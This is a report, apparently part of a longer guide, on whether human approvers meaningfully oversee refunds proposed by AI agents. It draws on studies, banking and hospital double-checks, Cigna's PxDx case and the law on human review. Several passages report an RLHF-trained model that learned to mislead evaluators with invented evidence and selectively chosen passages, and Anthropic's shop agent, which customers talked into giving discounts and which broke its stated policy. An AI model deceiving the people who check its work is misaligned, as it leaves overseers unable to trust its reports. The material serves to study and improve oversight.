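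People who saw the AI's explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only its answer and confidence. With beer reviews and law questions, explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. But with book reviews, people who saw explanations did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes, perhaps because most of those mistakes were obvious.

In their experiment described earlier, on making people think first, Buçinca and colleagues tested an error much like an omission in a summary. Participants looked at a photo of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient and left it off its list, although people could see it in the photo. Participants who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away followed the suggestion in 64% of these cases and picked the right ingredient in 8%. With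 designs that made them think first, participants followed the suggestion in 48% and picked the right ingredient in 27%. People without any AI were right 49% of the time, so the designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Bansal and colleagues prepared the explanations for the law questions by hand because they found no automated method that could produce reasonable ones. Language models can now write such explanations well. Newer results are mixed.

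*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that model-written explanations of law school admission questions helped people use right answers and correct wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations made people follow correct advice more often but did not clearly change how often they followed wrong advice. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge AI answers to science and maths problems that most of them couldn't solve. Some saw only arguments for the answer, and others saw arguments for and against it.

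| Experiment | Right advice accepted, without and with explanation | Wrong advice rejected or corrected, without and with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Palod and colleagues, arguments for | 60.4% → 74.0% | 45.8% → 42.0% |
| Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against | 60.4% → 67.7% | 45.8% → 53.1% |

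Palod and colleagues had 25 people in each group, so the differences between groups on wrong answers could be due to chance. Participants called the one-sided explanations helpful more often than the two-sided ones (83% against 72%), which suggests that a firm shouldn't choose a summary format by asking approvers which they like.

The results may differ because a law school question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find the flaw in a bad argument. In a refund case, the approver can compare the agent's reasoning with the shop's policy, but can't tell from the summary whether any relevant facts are missing.

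### What happens when approval is the goal

A model can also learn to write more convincing arguments for wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people evaluated a model's output before and after it was trained with rewards meant to imitate human approval. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage but had only 3 minutes, far too little time to read it all. In the other task, they had 10 minutes to test a computer program.

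| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, human ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, a few simple tests like those evaluators write | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained model's output as before, so laziness doesn't explain the rise. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. It also picked passages that supported the wrong answer, which made checking harder even for people who looked at the source. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later theoretical paper, treats this result as an example of how a flawed reward can shift a model to a different style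 of behaviour.

These were small models from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused much of the problem.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that the same could happen with oversight of agents. If tired people approve requests quickly and developers count those approvals as successes, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk and don't measure it. A retailer could create a milder version of this problem without training a model, by keeping whichever summary instructions get the most approvals. It would do better to choose the instructions that most often lead approvers to the right decision in fully investigated cases.

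### What to put in the approver's file

A better file usually takes longer to read. At the retailer, 10 extra seconds on each of 600 requests cost 50 dollars a day, while each additional percentage point in the catch rate saves about 18 dollars. The times in the table are guesses.

| Design | Extra time per request | Cost a day | Rise in catch rate needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fields taken directly from order records | 10 seconds | 50 dollars | 3 points |
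| Strongest reason to refuse | 15 seconds | 75 dollars | 4 points |
| Links to messages, used on one request in five | 18 seconds on average | 90 dollars | 5 points |
| Links to messages, used on every request | 90 seconds | 450 dollars | 25 points |
| Second summary beside the agent's | 20 seconds | 100 dollars | 6 points |

Including fields from order records probably gives the most benefit for the effort. Ordinary code can copy the delivery date, earlier claims and any money already returned straight from the databases, in the same order every time, so the agent can't omit or bury them. The file should show "earlier claims: none" instead of a blank, so that approvers can tell a clean record from a missing one. If the fields replace part of the agent's prose, they may also save time. They wouldn't reveal that the grinder's owner had changed their story, though, because that appears only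 in the chat.

The agent's summary could supply such facts by including the strongest reason to refuse the request. Palod and colleagues' result supports this, as does an exploratory analysis in *Confirmation bias*, which found that people who saw arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong. But Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain in overall accuracy from explaining two answers instead of one.

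Arguments against paying can also make approvers refuse more good requests. In a study by Palod and colleagues, two-sided explanations raised the rejection rate by 11 percentage points for wrong answers and 6 points for right answers, compared with one-sided explanations. The same changes in the refund queue would gain about $200 a day from refusing more bad requests and lose nearly $1,500 a day from refusing more good ones. The file should therefore include a reason against paying only when it is specific to the case, such as "customer first said the grinder had stopped working". A standard warning that the customer might be lying would make approvers more suspicious without giving them any information about the request.

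Some experimental evidence supports linking to the original messages. Palod and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. However, *Is That Clear?* notes that sources can also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may take the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A link should open the chat at the relevant message with the surrounding exchange visible, so that an approver who follows the link for "arrived cracked" also sees the earlier message. Five approvers would not have time to follow the links on every request, so the links suit large or doubtful cases best.

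A separate summariser is a second model that reads the chat and the records but hasn't talked to the customer or proposed a refund. If its summary replaces the agent's, the reviewer has no more to read, and the only added cost is running the model. It has no earlier decision to justify, but it still reads the customer's version of events and can distort it. *Framing Matters* (2026) examines how models' own decisions change when the wording of a case changes but the facts don't. The second model therefore shouldn't see the agent's summary or recommendation, and the firm shouldn't reward it for approvals.

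Two summaries side by side would give the approver more to read and no quick way to settle disagreements between them. The second model may work better as a checker. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking agents' accounts of their actions against the raw logs. At the retailer, the checker could compare each summary with the chat and records, and show the approver only the contradictions and important omissions. Most files would then take no longer to read, although the approver would still depend on the checker to catch what the summary left out.

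## Manager overrides and maker-checker controls

Human sign-off on refunds proposed by AI agents comes from two much older controls: the shop manager's override, and the bank's rule that one person prepares a payment and another approves it.

### The manager at the till

In a manager override, the till blocks a refund above a set amount until a manager enters a code or swipes a card. The control is mainly aimed at theft by cashiers. A cashier can record a refund for a kettle that nobody returned and take 60 dollars from the drawer. The cash still matches the till's record at closing, so the shop discovers the loss only when it counts its stock and finds a kettle missing. A manager who has to walk over to the till can see whether there is a customer, a kettle and a receipt.

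The override probably prevents some theft, but it's hard to say how much. In the National Retail Federation's 2023 security survey, US retailers attributed 29% of their inventory losses to theft by staff, but that figure covers every kind of staff theft, including goods carried out of the door. No public study seems to have compared refund theft in shops with and without manager approval.

A manager whom cashiers call over thirty times on a Saturday may leave the override card at the till, and the log will then show approvals that the manager never gave. A careful thief can avoid the override by keeping each refund below the limit that triggers it. The override also doesn't stop a manager from stealing, because the manager can approve a false refund alone.

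### The maker and the checker

Banks have one person, the maker, prepare a payment and another, the checker, approve it. This protects against theft, because an employee who wants to send the bank's money to a friend needs a colleague's help. It also protects against keying errors, such as an extra zero that turns $1,500 into $15,000.

In a strict version of maker-checker, the checker enters the amount from the customer's original instruction without seeing the maker's entry, and the software releases the payment only if the two amounts match. Most refund sign-off is closer to a looser version, in which the checker sees the completed form and presses "approve".

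### What changes when an agent prepares the refund

An agent has no use for the money, so the control is largely no longer needed to prevent theft by the maker. Keying errors also matter less. An agent may refund the wrong item, but ordinary code can check every request to ensure the refund doesn't exceed what the customer paid.

The main remaining risk is that customers can talk the agent into a refund. A customer who finds a story that works can use it again in another chat, and so can anyone who reads about it online. A refund approver usually can't question the customer or inspect the item, as a manager at the till could.

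Under maker-checker, two employees had to collude to steal. With an agent as the maker, one approver can do it alone by posing as a customer, talking the agent into proposing a refund and then approving it. A rule against approving one's own requests, like Stripe's, won't prevent this, because the agent is the requester on record. If the software assigns requests at random among five approvers, the false claim reaches the approver who made it one time in five, but if approvers can choose which requests to open, that approver can pick it out every time. The retailer should therefore let the software assign requests.

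### The independence condition

If each approver misses 30% of bad requests, adding a second approver can cut the share that gets through from 30% to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), but only if the second approver is as likely to catch a bad request that the first one missed as any other.

Suppose the second approver really looks at only half of the files and approves the rest because a colleague already has. The pair then misses

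0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 19.5%

which is more than twice as much.

Two approvers' errors may not be independent even if both read every file. Suppose half of the bad requests are easy to spot and each approver misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each approver misses 50%. Each approver misses 30% overall, but the pair misses 1% of the easy requests and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. If each approver misses 30% because the file leaves out the decisive fact, they miss the same requests, and the second approver catches none that the first one missed.

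Engineers who estimate the risk of human error, for instance in nuclear plants, have long allowed for this. Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* describes a standard method with five levels of dependence between one person's error and the next. The table applies the method's equations to two approvers who each miss 30% of bad requests. The first approver misses an average of 3.6 of the retailer's 12 bad requests a day.

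| Dependence | Chance that the second approver also misses | Missed by both | Extra bad requests stopped a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 30% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Low | 33.5% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Moderate | 40% | 12% | 2.2 |
| High | 65% | 19.5% | 1.3 |
| Complete | 100% | 30% | 0 |

High dependence gives the same result as a second approver who looks at half the files. The original equations are based largely on expert judgement, so the rows in between are rough estimates.

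Even an independent second approver is worth paying for only on large refunds. About 0.6% of the requests approved in the first review are bad. Leaving wrong refusals aside, if a second review costs $2 and catches 70% of these, it breaks even on refunds of about $470, compared with $143 for the first review. If the second approver looks at only half of the files but the retailer pays for all of them, the break-even refund is about $940.

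### Double-checking medicines in a children's hospital

Hospitals offer better evidence on double-checking than shops or banks do. At a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney, the rules required two nurses to check most medicines independently, without telling each other details such as the dose. In 2016 researchers shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses, and a reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked compared the observations with the patients' charts.

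Of the 3,563 doses that required a double-check, nurses checked only 36 (1%) independently. For 92.5% of the doses, a second nurse took part, but one nurse told the other at least one of the details, which researchers call a primed check. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. A hospital that looked only for a second signature would have found that its nurses nearly always followed the rules.

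These checks had no clear relation to errors. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and ward conditions, the result is compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. It provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because there were so few. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital.

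Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which a second check was optional. These doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, although nearly all of these checks were primed too. Nurses may have asked for help when they had a particular doubt, which gives the second person something to look for. They may also have been more careful on those occasions. The retailer could try something similar by letting approvers send a doubtful claim to a colleague with a specific question, instead of requiring two approvals for everything.

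Other research suggests why independent checks are rare. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of studies, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary as obstacles. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's units, found that primed checks had become a way to satisfy a rule requiring two signatures. One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

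Nurses know about these weaknesses but still want the checks. In the survey *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, nearly half said that two colleagues sometimes make the same error during a double-check, and 28% called the check an often superficial routine. Only 7% thought there were too many checks.

A randomised simulation published in 2026 tested checks that were meant to be independent. In it, 82 nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs. They found 66% of the errors alone and 78% in pairs. If their misses had been unrelated, the pairs would have found about 89%. The 78% is close to what we'd expect if the second nurse had checked only half of the doses, but it could also mean that some errors were hard for anyone to spot.

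Only the experienced nurses clearly benefited from working in pairs, finding 83% of errors instead of 63%. Nurses with less than five years' experience did no better in pairs. They found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they checked first in a pair, so knowing that someone else would check seems to have made them less careful.

### Slackening when someone else also checks

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment in which people watched an automated system for failures. Those who shared the job and expected no individual feedback cross-checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. As a result, the team did no better than one person.

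If the retailer's approvers slackened by the same 25%, each one's catch rate would fall from 70% to 52.5%. Two approvers together would then catch at most 77%, assuming their misses were unrelated, and would cost about twice as much as one approver who catches 70% alone.

In the same experiment, team members who expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and teams then had an advantage. A firm that uses two approvers should therefore measure each approver's performance separately. It could also avoid telling either approver whether anyone else will review the request.

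The effect may also occur when the other checker is a machine. Gizmodo reports an experiment in which people inspecting circuit boards found fewer defects after hearing that a competent robot had already inspected them. A refund approver is in a similar position because the agent has already looked at the claim.

### Citigroup's two payment errors

Citigroup, whose 2022 trading error was described earlier, has also made two large payment errors that passed a maker-checker control. On 11 August 2020 its subsidiary Citibank meant to send about 7.8 million dollars in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it mistakenly repaid the entire loan as well, sending almost 900 million dollars of its own money in total. The appeal ruling, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), restates the trial court's findings about how this happened.

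A maker entered the payment, a checker reviewed it and a manager gave final approval. The loan software could process the interest payment only as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, so staff had to direct the principal to an internal account. The manual required them to enter that account in three fields, but the maker filled in only one, and all three believed that was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank but didn't show the amount, and the staff expected the interest to leave anyway.

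If each person had missed 30% of errors independently, an error would have got past all three only 2.7% of the time. But they shared a false belief about the software, so each was almost certain to miss this one, and a fourth person with the same belief would have approved it too. The same could happen at the retailer. If all five approvers learned from the same outdated guide that the shop refunds opened software, they could read every file carefully and still approve every such claim.

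Citibank discovered the mistake the next day, but some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A trial judge ruled in 2021 that they could keep it, and an appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022. Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

The other error was far larger but cost the bank no money. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025), which cites an internal account of the event and people familiar with it. A sanctions filter had stopped four small payments, which remained stuck after the bank cleared them. Technical staff told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field already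 contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official assigned to check the payment also missed the error.

A third employee found the error 90 minutes after the payment was posted, by noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left Citigroup. It isn't clear whether the official who checked the payment read the amount and missed the error, or approved the payment without looking at the amount.

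The third person at Revlon's bank relied on the same mistaken understanding as the other two. In 2024, the third person looked at different evidence, the balances, where an error that was easy to miss on the payment form was apparently visible. At the retailer, a second approver who checks the card company's records could catch a double refund that a colleague missed in the chat.

Software could have flagged both amounts as suspicious without human judgement. A cap could have blocked the credit of 81 trillion dollars, and a warning that showed the total could have alerted Citibank's staff to the Revlon payment. Gandel and Franklin also report that Citigroup had 10 near misses of at least a billion dollars in 2024 and 13 in 2023, in which it processed a wrong amount but could recover the money. We can't calculate the checkers' catch rate from these figures because we don't know how many errors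 the checkers stopped.

### An AI manager in Anthropic's office shop

A firm might hope to avoid tired or hurried approvers by having another AI agent approve refunds, as Fin's software now allows. Anthropic tried something similar in its own office. The results show what can happen when the approver is too much like the requester, but they are not evidence about human attention because the approver was a model.

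In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop for staff in San Francisco in 2025. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube, and the shop lost money. Claudius announced that it would end the discount codes but was offering them again within days.

For the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many.

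That ratio alone doesn't show that the manager was lax, since even the careful approver described earlier approves nearly every request. But this shop's customers included many staff who were trying to trick it, so bad requests were probably far more common than at the retailer. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the approved requests the shop should have refused, so the share of bad requests the manager caught is unknown.

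The shift from discounts to refunds is more informative, because a shop loses the whole price on a refund and only part of it on a discount. Suppose a shop used to give 100 discounts of 2 dollars and 20 refunds of 10 dollars, worth 400 dollars. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, it gives 20 discounts and 60 refunds, worth 640 dollars. These amounts are invented, and Anthropic doesn't give the real totals. Still, a firm that sets a strict limit on one kind of concession should track all the others.

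The AI manager and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many of the same blind spots. When an engineer asked to fix a price for a large quantity of onions to buy in January, both were ready to agree. A staff member then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Despite its different instructions and role, the manager apparently didn't recognise the problem any better than Claudius did.

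The shop became more profitable in the second phase, but Anthropic suspects this may have happened despite the manager. The company had also switched to newer models, shown Claudius what each item cost and told it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers this research one of the most effective changes. Because all this happened over the same period, the fall in discounts may not be due to the manager either.

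These models are about a year old, and current ones may be harder to talk into refunds. But two copies of a better model would probably still share its remaining weaknesses. Using a model from another company might reduce the number of shared weaknesses, though models trained on similar text could easily make similar mistakes.

A retailer can measure that overlap before relying on a second checker, whether a person or a model. It could give both checkers the same 100 requests that a full investigation has shown to be bad, and make sure neither sees the other's answers. If each misses 30 and both miss the same 9, their errors look independent. If they miss 25 of the same requests, the second checker catches only 5 of the 30 that got past the first.

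## Rubber-stamping: telling empty approval from justified approval

Rubber-stamping is approving a request without an examination that could have led to refusal. The test is whether the approver would have refused a bad request. Suppose an approver opens the payment record for a 160-dollar grinder, sees that the card company hasn't already refunded the customer, and approves the refund. That approval passes the test as a check against double refunds, because an earlier refund in the record would have changed the decision. A colleague who approves the same refund without reading it fails the test, even though the customer gets the same money and the log looks the same.

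Even careful approvers miss some bad requests, so the test has to use probabilities. It also has to measure whether refusals depend on the request being bad, since someone who refuses one request in fifty at random turns down 2% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. Subtracting the percentage of good requests refused from the percentage of bad requests refused does this. The careful approver described earlier scores 74 percentage points (75% minus 1%), while the random refuser and someone who approves everything both score zero.

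Automation bias, fatigue, the rarity of bad requests and gaps in the file can all lead to rubber-stamping, even when the approver isn't lazy. For example, an approver whose file lacks the payment record can check the amounts properly and still approve every double refund. For small refunds, an empty approval may be sensible, as long as the firm doesn't count the refund as reviewed.

### What an approval rate can show

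If 2% of requests are bad, a perfect approver approves 98% of all requests, a careful one might approve 97.5%, and someone who never opens a file approves 100%. A high approval rate is therefore a poor indicator of whether anyone is checking.

A long run without a refusal looks more suspicious. If 2% of requests are bad, the chance that 150 in a row include no bad one is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so a perfect approver would rarely approve all of a given 150. But the retailer's team handles four batches of that size a day, so even a perfect team would approve an entire batch about once every five days. If the agent improved and only 0.5% of requests were bad, the chance for each batch would be 47%.

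In 20 working days, one approver handles about 2,400 requests, of which about 48 are bad. An approver who refuses none of the 2,400 has almost certainly missed dozens of bad requests. However, a normal number of refusals doesn't prove that an approver is checking requests properly, because one who knows that the firm watches the refusal rate can refuse a few at random.

Comparing approvers' refusal counts helps only if the software assigns requests at random, and even then a lower count may not mean less careful review. Over those 20 days, the careful approver refuses about 60 requests, 36 of them bad and 24 legitimate. A colleague who refuses only 36, all of them bad, could look lax despite stopping just as many bad requests and turning away no honest customers.

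### Decision times, opened files and later explanations

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on each decision, how often they override the agent and how many planted errors they catch. Decision time is the easiest to record. An approver who decides in 3 seconds can't have read even a 60-word summary. A long decision time proves much less, because the approver may have left the file open while doing something else. If the firm sets a minimum time, approvers may learn to wait before they click.

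A log of opened documents is more informative because it shows the most an approver could have caught. If an approver opens the payment record in 30% of files, chosen without regard to suspicion, they can catch at most 30% of the double refunds that only this record reveals. The real figure may be lower, since approvers may not read the records they open. The log is useless if the software opens every document automatically.

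The firm can also ask approvers to explain a decision afterwards. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers what happened in a completed case, what evidence they used and where they could have intervened, then checking their answers against the record. An approver who handles 120 files a day may simply have forgotten one, so it's better to ask on the same day.

A reviewer's fluent explanation is weak evidence that they checked a claim, because people can explain choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches, and often gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Questions about facts are harder to bluff than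 questions about reasons, so the retailer could ask whether the grinder photo showed a serial number instead of why the claim seemed sound.

### Planting bad requests in the queue

These signs are only indirect evidence of how approvers handle bad requests. The retailer can measure this directly by adding requests it knows to be bad and counting how many the approvers refuse, provided the software blocks payment of any they approve.

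Suppose the approvers catch 21 of 30 planted requests. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 83%. If we ignore wrong refusals, the break-even amount for a review could be from about 120 to 190 dollars. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 320 planted requests.

Far fewer than 30 planted requests are enough to expose an approver who checks nothing. An approver with a true catch rate of 70% would miss four in a row less than 1% of the time. The approval rate over the same four requests would not show whether the approver was checking. The firm still has to re-examine a sample of refusals, because someone who refuses everything would catch all 30 planted requests.

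Reid and colleagues recommend comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what a thorough examination finds. The gap shows which known kinds of error the review misses. For the comparison, they suggest using invented cases, replays of near misses, or past cases that someone has re-examined with enough time and resources.

A planted refund request must look real when the approver checks it. An approver who looks up the order and finds no such customer can tell that the request is a test, so the retailer would need to create matching orders, payments and delivery scans. Adapting real bad requests from earlier months is probably easier than inventing new ones.

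Planting requests also raises the share of bad ones in the queue. If the retailer adds all 30 on one day, the share rises from 2% to 6.7%, and approvers who notice may become more suspicious than usual. If it adds five a day, the share rises only to 2.8%, and the test takes six days. The retailer should tell approvers that it plants requests, but not which ones. If it kept the tests secret, approvers would probably find out, and they could easily see the tests as a trap.

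### False threat images at airports

Airports have used planted tests for decades. A system called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the software then shows them whether they caught or missed the planted image. This gives screeners practice with objects they almost never see in real bags, and the airport gets a record of what each person detects.

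These records can show when attention falls. Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, used them to study screeners at an Australian airport. When bags came through quickly, detection declined after about ten minutes at the screen. Real bombs are far too rare for an airport to detect this pattern from them alone.

For the same reason, it is harder to show that planted images improve the detection of real threats. The laboratory result described earlier suggests that they could, because scattering known targets among ordinary pictures helped people find rare ones. But screeners may recognise images they have seen before or notice a badly blended edge, and then their scores measure familiarity with the test. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, concluded that reliable individual scores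 require a large image library and data gathered over a long period.

A planted image also tests only one part of the job. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators got banned items past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although US airports had used such images for years. Those attempts also tested body scanners and hand searches, so they don't show that screeners read X-rays badly. Similarly, a refund approver might do well on planted photos of the wrong product while the software pays refunds that approvers have refused.

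### Cigna's doctors and their 1.2 seconds

The best-documented allegation of mass rubber-stamping concerns the US health insurer Cigna, although its doctors were signing refusals to pay rather than concessions. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, and enough time to read about five words per claim.

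The system, called PxDx (procedure to diagnosis), compares the code for a test with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that test necessary. According to former employees, doctors then signed off on the mismatches in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing off on 50 took ten seconds.

Alan Muney, who helped develop the system, told ProPublica that small claims had cost more to review than to pay. The refund queue has the same break-even problem, which the retailer solves by paying small claims without review. On this account, Cigna instead refused some of them without review. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about 2.4 million dollars, or roughly 135 dollars per claim.

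Errors of this kind can stay hidden even though the patient knows about the refusal. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so wrong denials could be common even if complaints were rare. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover, did appeal. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his records and upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. A longer review therefore does not guarantee a better decision.

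Cigna rejected the report as full of errors. Its published reply describes PxDx as simple code-matching, without algorithms or AI, for about 50 low-cost procedures. Cigna says the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It also says that it pays 94% of the claims automatically and that its medical directors review those where the codes don't match. Readers can't tell from the 94% figure whether anyone examined the other 6%, and the reply doesn't mention the 1.2 seconds.

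Cigna's strongest defence is probably that the list was right. If a test is unnecessary for every diagnosis missing from the list, refusing to pay may be justified without a doctor. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing, and signing this way won't catch a mistyped code or a patient who is an exception.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, arguing that its insurance plans promised decisions by a medical director. Cigna replied that doctors did make those decisions. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). California law also allows only a licensed health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and Drozd reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on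 a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. Drozd dismissed three of the six plaintiffs' claims about PxDx after Cigna presented evidence that the system hadn't been used to refuse their insurance claims. According to Courthouse News, he also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Cigna (2025) later denied in its formal answer that its decisions broke federal benefits law.

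By August 2026, two of the six named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut. The two sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

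The dispute over the plans' wording is relevant to ordinary firms. A retailer that tells customers "a manager reviews every claim over 50 dollars" has made a promise about how it handles claims. If its managers approve claims without reviewing them, it may have misled customers even if every decision is correct.

### "A person approved it, so it was supervised"

After a bad refund, a firm may argue that because a person approved it, the agent was supervised and that person is responsible. A click on "approve" doesn't establish either claim. It counts as supervision only if five other conditions are met.

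| Premise | How it can fail at the retailer | Who can fix it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The approver had authority to refuse | A sales manager reverses every refusal | The firm |
| The approver had the necessary information | The file omits the card company's refund | The firm |
| The approver had time | A surge leaves 30 seconds per file | The firm |
| The approver was competent | Nobody explained that opened software is excluded | Mostly the firm |
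| There was a real chance of refusal | The approver misses every planted request | The firm and the approver |

The last premise restates the counterfactual test. The other four make it possible for an approver to pass that test but don't guarantee it, because someone with full authority, a good file, ample time and long experience can still approve without reading the file.

An approver can also fail to supervise a refund without being mainly responsible for that failure. If the first four premises hold and the approver never opens the file, nobody has supervised the refund, and the approver is partly responsible. If the approver had only 30 seconds and half the facts, the refund was still unsupervised, but most of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the queue. A signature alone doesn't show which of these happened.

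Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of a complex automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, protecting the technology and its designers much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts emphasised operators' errors although the systems had left them with confusing information or limited control. Refund approvers risk similar blame, on a smaller scale, if the firm disciplines them for bad refunds they could not have detected from their files.

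One reply is that approvers who can't check a refund can refuse to sign or report the problem. This is somewhat persuasive for a well-paid doctor with a professional licence, but less so for a new employee with a target of 15 files an hour. Even that employee shouldn't record a check they didn't do.

Holding people responsible may make them more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students who expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors with an automated aid. But accountability can work only where checking is possible, which it may not be if the payment record is missing from the file. An approver who fears blame for bad refunds may also refuse more good ones.

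In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies. He found that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them, and that the policies can make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. He also proposes that the public be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

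The child-welfare workers described earlier are a partial counterexample, because they overrode many wrong scores. But their job gave them the means to check the scores, so their success is consistent with asking for evidence that review works in each setting. Imperfect review can still be better than none if it stops enough bad decisions to cover its cost and nobody relaxes other controls because of it. A shop could reasonably adopt the first part of Green's proposal by testing approvers with planted requests before relying on them, though it doesn't need to hold a public hearing before changing its refund process.

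### What the law asks of a human reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm can't avoid this restriction by adding a token human reviewer. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. These criteria correspond closely to three of the five premises.

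In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. By analogy, an AI agent's recommendation might count as the decision if approvers merely follow it, though a 98% approval rate alone shouldn't settle that question.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of these rules. A decision is now "solely" automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it, and firms judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act allows more automated decisions than before, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. For significant decisions, a firm must inform the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

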